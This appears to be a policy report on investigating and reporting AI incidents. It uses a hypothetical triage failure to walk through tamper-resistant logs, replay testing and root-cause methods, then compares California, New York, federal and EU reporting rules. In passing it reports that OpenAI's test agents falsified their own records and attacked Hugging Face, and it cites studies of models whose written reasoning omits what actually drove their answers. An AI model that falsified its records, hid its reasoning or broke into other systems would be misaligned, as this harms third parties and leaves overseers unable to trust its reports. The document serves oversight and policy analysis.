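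Sidhu and colleagues warn that deployers may not be able to capture everything users give a system, and that the memory systems of current agents may not support an investigation. A hospital should therefore test its records before it needs them by choosing one patient at random and trying to reconstruct that patient's score.

A *tamper-resistant log* makes later changes visible. In one common design, the software computes a short code, or hash, from each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the following entry. The operator can send the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, so that nobody can rewrite the whole log without detection.

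Matching hashes only prove that nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them. They will still match if the software recorded the wrong thing, or nothing at all. The agents OpenAI tested in July had falsified some of their own records, so the program that writes the log should run where the agent cannot reach it.

### Replaying a decision

Once investigators have the model and its inputs, they can run the decision again. The new output may differ from the original, because many systems choose randomly among likely words. Outputs can vary even with this randomness turned off. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked one model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order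 of some calculations and therefore the rounding. When the researchers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Most operators don't use such software, so one replay proves little. Suppose the updated assistant gives a patient's record a dangerously low priority in 70 of 100 runs, and the old one does so in only 5. This is good evidence that the update greatly increased the risk for this patient, even though nobody can reproduce the exact run. It doesn't show whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient, which is a separate, medical question.

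Replays can also give false reassurance. Suppose engineers repair the assistant, run it 3,000 times on past patients and find no dangerous scores. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none in 3,000 runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore cannot rule out a rate near 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* independent runs without a failure.

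Even at a rate of 0.1%, the assistant could make many dangerous errors because it scores so many patients. If each of the 40 hospitals sees 250 patients a day and the assistant scores each patient five times, it produces 50,000 scores a day. At 0.1%, 50 of those would be dangerous each day, or 1,050 in three weeks. These would account for all 60 deaths if one in every 17 or 18 led to a death. To show with the same confidence that the assistant makes no more than one dangerous error a day, the engineers would need 150,000 clean runs.

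The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the engineers recognise every dangerous score, and that the past patients resemble future ones. The last assumption matters most here because the fault affects sepsis. If 2% of arrivals have sepsis, 3,000 randomly chosen records include only about 60 sepsis patients. Even if the system fails on none of those 60, its failure rate for the people most at risk could still be as high as about 5%. The engineers should test thousands of sepsis records, including unusual ones, rather than run a few records many times.

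### Asking the model why

When asked why it gave a patient a low priority, the assistant will usually produce a fluent answer, but the answer may be wrong. Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

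Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this record is more useful than an explanation they produce afterwards, though it can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and current models' rates may be quite different.

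Investigators should keep the assistant's written reasoning but use it only to suggest what to test. Suppose the assistant wrote that a patient seemed anxious rather than ill. Engineers can remove the word "anxious" from the nurse's note and run the record again. If the share of dangerously low scores falls from 70% to 8%, the word probably mattered. If the share barely changes, the stated reason was probably not the real one, or not the only one.

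### Choosing a root-cause method

Replays can show which input or version produced a bad score, but not why the company released that version or why 40 hospitals used it for three weeks. Investigators have several methods for finding these causes.

The simplest method is *five whys*, which Toyota made popular. In the hospital case, a team might trace the late treatment to the low score, then to the update, and finally to tests that missed the fault because they included few sepsis patients. A small team can do this in an afternoon. But the method follows only one chain of causes, so a team that began by asking why the nurse had trusted the score would reach a different answer, such as understaffing.

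A *fault tree* traces a death back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and engineers can attach probabilities to these. The result can mislead them if they treat related failures as independent. Suppose the assistant ranks 10% of sepsis patients too low and nurses working alone would miss 10%. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that both fail. But if a low score reassures nurses so much that they miss half of the patients the assistant gets wrong, both fail for 5% of patients, and the nurses are a much weaker safeguard than the fault tree implied.

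*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a method designed specifically for investigating incidents involving AI agents. It divides the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. According to the paper, public incident databases usually lack this material because much of it is sensitive.

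For the triage assistant, the update might have weakened the model's medical knowledge (a system factor), a changed form might have stopped sending patients' temperatures (a contextual factor), or the assistant might have received the temperature but misjudged it (a cognitive error). Each cause needs a different repair, since retraining the model would not help if the temperature never reached it.

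Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sets out a method in the *CAST Handbook* (2019) that treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation or industry. Investigators map everyone who was supposed to keep the process safe, and the instructions and information that passed between them. They then ask what each person or organisation was responsible for, what they did, and why it made sense to them at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses that affected several of them, such as poor communication or pressure to cut costs.

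In the hospital case, the nurses might have believed that the company had tested the new version on sepsis. The company might have believed that the developer's update only made the model faster, and the developer might have believed that its customers would test any medical use. Each belief might have been reasonable, yet nobody tested the assistant on sepsis patients after the update. Nobody sent the patients' final diagnoses back to the company, so it could not tell that the scores had become worse. Firing a nurse or retraining the model would not fix either problem.

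Leveson's method takes more time and skill than the others and doesn't estimate how much each weakness contributed. An investigator can also keep widening the scope until everyone shares the blame and nobody has a specific repair to make. But the method is the best choice for a failure that kills many people, because several organisations have usually failed to stop it. Ezell and colleagues' categories can guide the technical part of the same investigation. For example, they would help explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Leveson's questions would help explain why the company's earlier warnings did not reach the people who restarted the tests.

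### The after-action report and the restart

An *after-action report* should let someone who was not involved follow the failure from the first warning to the repair. Its timeline should distinguish records from estimates. The report should also give the evidence for each cause, the explanations investigators rejected and why, and what remains unknown. Each repair needs a person responsible, a deadline and a test of whether it worked.

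Several groups have published standard forms for recording the facts of an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe one by Dixon and Frase (2025) that covers the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The OECD's common framework (2025) has 29 criteria, and Sidhu and colleagues propose another template. Standard forms make it possible to compare failures at different companies, but a short entry under "cause" can make a guess look like a finding. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers also keep more detailed records and give them to investigators on request.

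The federal practices ask operators to verify and strengthen containment before restarting. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart. This would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when the company restarted its tests before it fully understood what its agents had been doing. The agencies also encourage operators to use independent auditors. Critics told Johnson's publication that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups and should use established cybersecurity firms. Such firms have more experience with break-ins, but investigating a fatal triage error would also require doctors and statisticians.

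For the hospitals, the main question is whether the repaired assistant is safe, not containment. A gradual restart can provide evidence of safety that replays cannot. If two of the 40 hospitals go first, they will produce 2,500 scores a day. At a failure rate of 0.1%, two or three of those scores would be dangerous each day, and the chance of seeing none in two days would be less than 1%. This works only if an experienced nurse ranks every patient before seeing the software's score, so that the nurse can catch an error before it does harm.

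### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The last three federal practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that they include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. All of this is voluntary, but the White House had used much stronger language a week earlier.

On 9 October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications and other incidents, the leaders of President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company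 would face.

The statement cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, not a law. Trump has called his accord with them "morally binding", and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that want government contracts still have good reason to comply, but a developer that stayed silent would not clearly have broken any federal rule.

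"Immediately" also needs a starting point. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. The company was late if the deadline runs from discovery, but may not have been if it runs from when the company has confirmed the facts. The task force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards those affected and the public, which is more than any operator can give on the first day.

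The government is designing a permanent process. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that a 120-day period began when the task force's charter was adopted on 15 October and ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and a vice-chair of the task force, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that on 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards. The task force also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

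These plans focus on security, so they could miss the triage failure, in which nobody broke in and the software never left its permitted environment. The definition of a control incident could miss it for the same reason. The demand is addressed to companies that make models, but hospitals would be the first to learn of the deaths.

An older federal system might cover those deaths. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, Food and Drug Administration rules give a hospital ten working days to report a death that the device may have caused or contributed to, and generally give the manufacturer 30 calendar days. Some software that only advises clinicians is not regulated as a device, and a developer that only licenses a model to the manufacturer would not normally have to report. Michael's system could close part of this gap by accepting deployers' reports of deaths and passing them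 to the health regulator and the developer on the same day.

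## Reporting laws in California and New York

The White House has demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents but has no law to enforce this, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to report any *critical safety incident* to the state, and their nearly identical definitions of the term leave out most of the ways an AI system could kill someone.

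### What California requires

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). All frontier developers must report incidents. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year are *large frontier developers* and have further duties, such as publishing how they manage catastrophic risks.

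There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

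A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

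The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include a cause or a death toll, and the developer may correct it later but isn't required to.

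The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The office can pass them to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to a State of California list of agency reports. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies currently meet the thresholds for large developers, so the office may have to keep its figures vague to avoid identifying one of them.

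Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. By comparison, a carmaker that withholds crash reports from NHTSA risks a penalty of up to about $139 million. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, says that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news stories, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

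### New York's 72 hours

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble California's, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The main difference that remains is the deadline. New York State Assembly's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Suppose a hospital sends a developer strong evidence on a Monday, and the developer takes ten days to confirm it. In New York the report is due that Thursday. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the evidence, which would make the report due 25 days after the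 hospital's message. New York's wording is better because a company can't gain time by investigating slowly.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models someone develops, deploys or operates in New York |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
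| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
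| First annual report | Due 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |
| Duty to tell affected people | None | None |

The new office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026)). On 10 November it opened a website where large developers must register (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). DIGIT can also write rules requiring more information after an incident, which could include the causes and follow-up reports that the Act leaves out.

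Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, also with a 72-hour deadline. KPMG notes that it is the first of the three to require independent audits, starting in 2028.

### Which employees can speak up

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

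Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the Act narrowed which employees it protects. An engineer who works on speed or cost might be the first to notice a dangerous fault but would not be covered. The Act also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how the public learned of the dispute inside OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge account.

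This part of SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who found that an update was causing sepsis errors, because ordinary medical error is not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, but the faulty update might not have broken any law. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health, and it also covers former employees and many contractors. This employee might therefore be safer in New York, even though the state's AI law has no whistleblower section.

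### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The Act's wording explains most of this. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the breach fell far short of the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if someone is hurt.

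The clause on deception is the closest fit, because it doesn't require any injury. Some agents had falsified their own records, although the cases that outside investigators found were small, obvious tests. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking rather than their honesty. California would still have to show that the deception was meant to defeat OpenAI's controls and that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and neither is clear. Snow's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but a court could disagree.

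Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If companies report no incidents in a year, the state can't easily tell whether none occurred or companies failed to report them.

### What lawmakers removed

The bill was broader until its last weeks. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the legislative session ended, lists the changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, so fewer near misses would have to be reported. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Companies would send the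 state, but not the public, their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's original text was also wider. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of its controls, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The Hugging Face breach would have had a good chance of qualifying.

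SB 1047, an earlier California bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, was stricter. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way of shutting them down, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight of the state's members of Congress called the risks "hypothetical".

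Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's reportable incidents, like those in New York's original text, included autonomous behaviour that raised the risk of serious harm. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the breach. Its annual audits would have begun only in 2026, so OpenAI might not have completed its first audit by July, and an auditor might not have noticed the agents' message board. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna thinks regulation should be federal.

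### The case for a narrow threshold

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to "make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An office that receives hundreds of minor reports may overlook the one that needs an urgent response, and each report takes the developer's staff away from working on the problem. While SB 53 was before the governor, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' burdens (Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025)). A threshold based on deaths and the dollar value of damage is at least easier to apply than one based on how worrying an event seems.

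Two think tank publications also give reasons to start with modest requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that transparency is the right first step because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter policies, since lawmakers who act too soon may lock in ineffective ones.

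But that supports a wider reporting duty, even if other rules stay light. If nothing qualifies as an incident, the annual report will contain no evidence. The Carnegie report itself says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Fear of too many reports justifies excluding routine break-ins, but an agent attacking another company without instructions is not routine. In August, even OpenAI asked California to extend the law to intrusions by models in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). That change would have covered the breach, but not a fatal medical error.

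### The triage failure, clause by clause

In the hospital hypothetical, a faulty update led to 60 deaths in 40 hospitals. Suppose that this happened in 2027, when both laws are in force, and that some of the hospitals are in California and some are in New York.

Only the company that trained the underlying model could have a duty to report. The hospitals did not train a model, and the software company would be a frontier developer only if it had used more than 10²⁶ operations itself, which fine-tuning another company's model would rarely take. A highly capable model trained with less computing power than that would fall outside both laws, no matter how many hospitals relied on it.

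**Were there more than 50 victims?** There were in the hypothetical, but the developer would have only an estimate. With 260 deaths recorded and 200 expected, the 95% margin of error is about 32 deaths (1.96 × √260), so the true excess could be anywhere from 28 to 92. Serious injuries also count, and survivors of sepsis can lose a limb or their kidneys when treatment is delayed. The total would very likely pass 50 once the hospitals added these patients.

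**Was it a single incident?** Neither law defines "single incident". The developer could argue that there were 60 incidents, because each patient had a separate score, a different nurse and often a different hospital. The state could answer that one update caused them all. Courts have faced a similar question in insurance, where the amount a policy pays can depend on the number of "occurrences". California's courts generally count causes, so one bad update would be one occurrence. New York's highest court instead counts each unfortunate event, and in 2007 it treated each person's asbestos injury linked to General Electric's turbines as a separate occurrence. These cases are about insurance policies and don't settle what either AI law means.

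The law is better read as counting the update as one incident, at least in California, where courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. Much of the harm from a widely used model is spread in small amounts across many places, and the law would seldom apply to it if each place counted as a separate incident.

Ordinary error is not a listed kind of harm, and this decides the matter. The assistant did not help anyone build a weapon, and it did not launch a cyberattack or evade anyone's control. A nurse who carelessly put a sepsis patient at the back of the queue would not be guilty of murder or assault, but at worst of involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list. The nurses also saw the scores and could override them, which is some human oversight, though perhaps not much on a crowded night. The result would be the same if 6,000 patients had died. It might change if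 the assistant's written reasoning showed that it had lowered the scores deliberately.

Of the other kinds of incident, only loss of control might apply. The update was authorised, so nobody had tampered with the weights, and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer. Loss of control requires only one death or injury, and neither law defines it. A regulator could argue that a developer has lost control of a model whose behaviour it neither intended nor noticed. But the engineers could restore the old version whenever they chose, so most courts would probably say they had kept control.

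The developer would therefore not have to report anything under either law's deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days. A nurse or relative could still report through the states' public channels, but the offices have to review only the reports from developers and may ignore those from the public.

### Federal rules on cyber incidents and medical devices

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can allow them to postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

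The triage update would not count, because nobody gained unauthorised access. The rule could apply if an attacker had planted the fault, or if a listed developer's own agents broke into its network, as OpenAI's did in July. SEC disclosures are public, so investors could learn of a costly breach within days while a state report on the same event stayed confidential.

The Food and Drug Administration's rules suit the hospital case much better. They require a report after a single death, even without a crime or loss of control, and a hospital need only have information reasonably suggesting that the device played a part. The hospital has ten working days to report to both the agency and the manufacturer. The manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days, but only five working days if it learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Withdrawing a fatal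 update would probably count as such action.

None of this applies unless the triage assistant counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not rely mainly on them. A nurse who has a minute per patient and sees only an unexplained score can't review its basis, so the assistant would probably be a device. The company might dispute this and file no reports in the meantime.

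The deadline also depends on when a hospital becomes aware of the problem. No single hospital is likely to notice the pattern, so under a ten-day rule the first report could come weeks after the first death. The agency publishes device reports in a searchable database, without patients' names. Federal law generally keeps a hospital's own report out of private lawsuits unless the hospital knew it was false. SB 53 and RAISE keep reports from the public but have no similar rule for lawsuits.

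### Who has to tell the families

SB 53, RAISE, the SEC's rule and the device rules don't require anyone to notify the victims' families. SB 53 and RAISE ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would not cover a developer that falsely told relatives the software had worked properly. RAISE gives individuals no right to sue over a breach of the Act. Both laws preserve existing rights, so families could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

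An older California law goes further. It requires hospitals to report an adverse event that causes a patient's death to the state health department within five days of detecting it, or within 24 hours if the danger to patients is continuing. By then the hospital must also have told the patient or the person responsible for them. This comes close to England's duty of candour, and it applies whether a surgeon or a program made the error. But the event must have caused the death. A hospital that saw only a 20% chance that it did might decide it had no duty to tell anyone. Families in other states would depend on their own state's rules.

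### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a national AI policy and fewer "onerous and excessive" state laws. The White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them. When KPMG updated its comparison in August, it was unclear whether the administration would challenge the three states' safety laws.

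Congress could override these state laws directly, and several members have proposed doing so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By late July the House also had the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

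Senate negotiators were working on a third approach in September. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals had displaced the state laws by mid-November, when New York was still preparing to enforce its own.

In California and New York, each state's office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and developers may then follow the federal standard instead. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't meet the federal standard breaks state law, even if the standard is voluntary at the federal level. New York also requires developers to send the state a copy of every report. California doesn't, so a developer there could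 switch to federal reporting and leave the state's emergency office uninformed.

These bills matter less to the families of the sepsis patients than the debate over them suggests. The House draft targets laws on developing AI models, so it would probably leave California's rule for hospitals in place. A broader ban on state AI laws might not affect that rule either, because the rule doesn't mention AI.

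## The EU AI Act: serious-incident reports and access to evidence

Under the AI laws of California and New York, nobody would have to report the 60 deaths in the triage case, because ordinary medical error is not a listed harm. The EU AI Act covers much more. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

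The Act creates two reporting duties. Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as emergency patient triage. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Neither article gives a bereaved family the right to see a report. A family that wants the evidence has to rely mainly on a separate EU law about defective products.

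### What Article 73 requires

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's current wording. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

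The word "indirectly" matters in hospitals, where a person usually makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The triage failure is almost the same. The Commission would count a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. It would exclude harm from users' unexpected errors, but a nurse who follows the score is using the software as intended.

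This test is hard to apply when a failure shows up only in statistics. In the earlier compensation example, the fault almost certainly caused some of the deaths, but the chance that it caused any given death was only 20%. Article 73 requires only a suspicion, so the software company should report the deaths as a group, even though it could argue that no single death passes the test.

If the hospital identifies a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the hospital takes over the provider's duties.

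### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately.

The provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance applies this rule to software updates, changed settings, edited logs and overwritten training data. The company doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission, so it can copy the faulty version of the triage assistant, send each authority a short notice and restore the old version the same hour. The Commission should state in the final guidance that permission isn't needed, because a cautious lawyer might read the draft as a reason to wait.

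Authorities can examine the documentation and the data that the provider used to train and test the system. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed. If they cannot get information about the general-purpose model that the system is built on, they can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Office has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. That information could show whether the update changed the model or only the software around it.

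A hospital that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, although each country decides how far to fine public bodies. Oddly, the Act's list of fines omits a provider's failure to report under Article 73, so national law sets that penalty.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to *general-purpose models with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

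The Act does not specify how long that is. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for developers that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance. The deadlines below come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, and from the text of Article 73.

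| Type of harm | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" of EU law across several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
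| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The first report under the Code gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response and any advice to the authorities. The developer includes only what it knows so far. The root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come later.

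The developer then updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It can report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

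Signatories must also watch the news, research papers and incident databases, and give other companies and users a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In the triage case, the model's developer would depend on these sources, because it would not see patients' outcomes itself.

The Code might also have covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which California's law did not cover, because the Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks. It is unclear whether an attack during testing would count. The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and one of the two models involved was an internal prototype, but act legal reads the Code as applying throughout a model's life.

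### Which duties apply now

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then were given until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

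The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 and made the position of Article 73 less clear. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date remained 2 August 2026.

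Some therefore treat the reporting duty as already binding. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* does so for many of the products in Annex I. The wording gives this view some support, because the original Act delayed the classification of these products "and the corresponding obligations", and the Omnibus deleted that phrase. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead gives the postponed dates for the duty.

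The central bank is probably right. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A working paper from the Council of the EU notes that Article 6 does not apply until December 2027, and without it there is no legal basis for calling any system high-risk. Article 111 also supports the bank's reading, because if a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed date, the Act's rules for such systems apply only if its design later changes significantly. Article 73 is therefore formally in force but has no systems to cover until December 2027.

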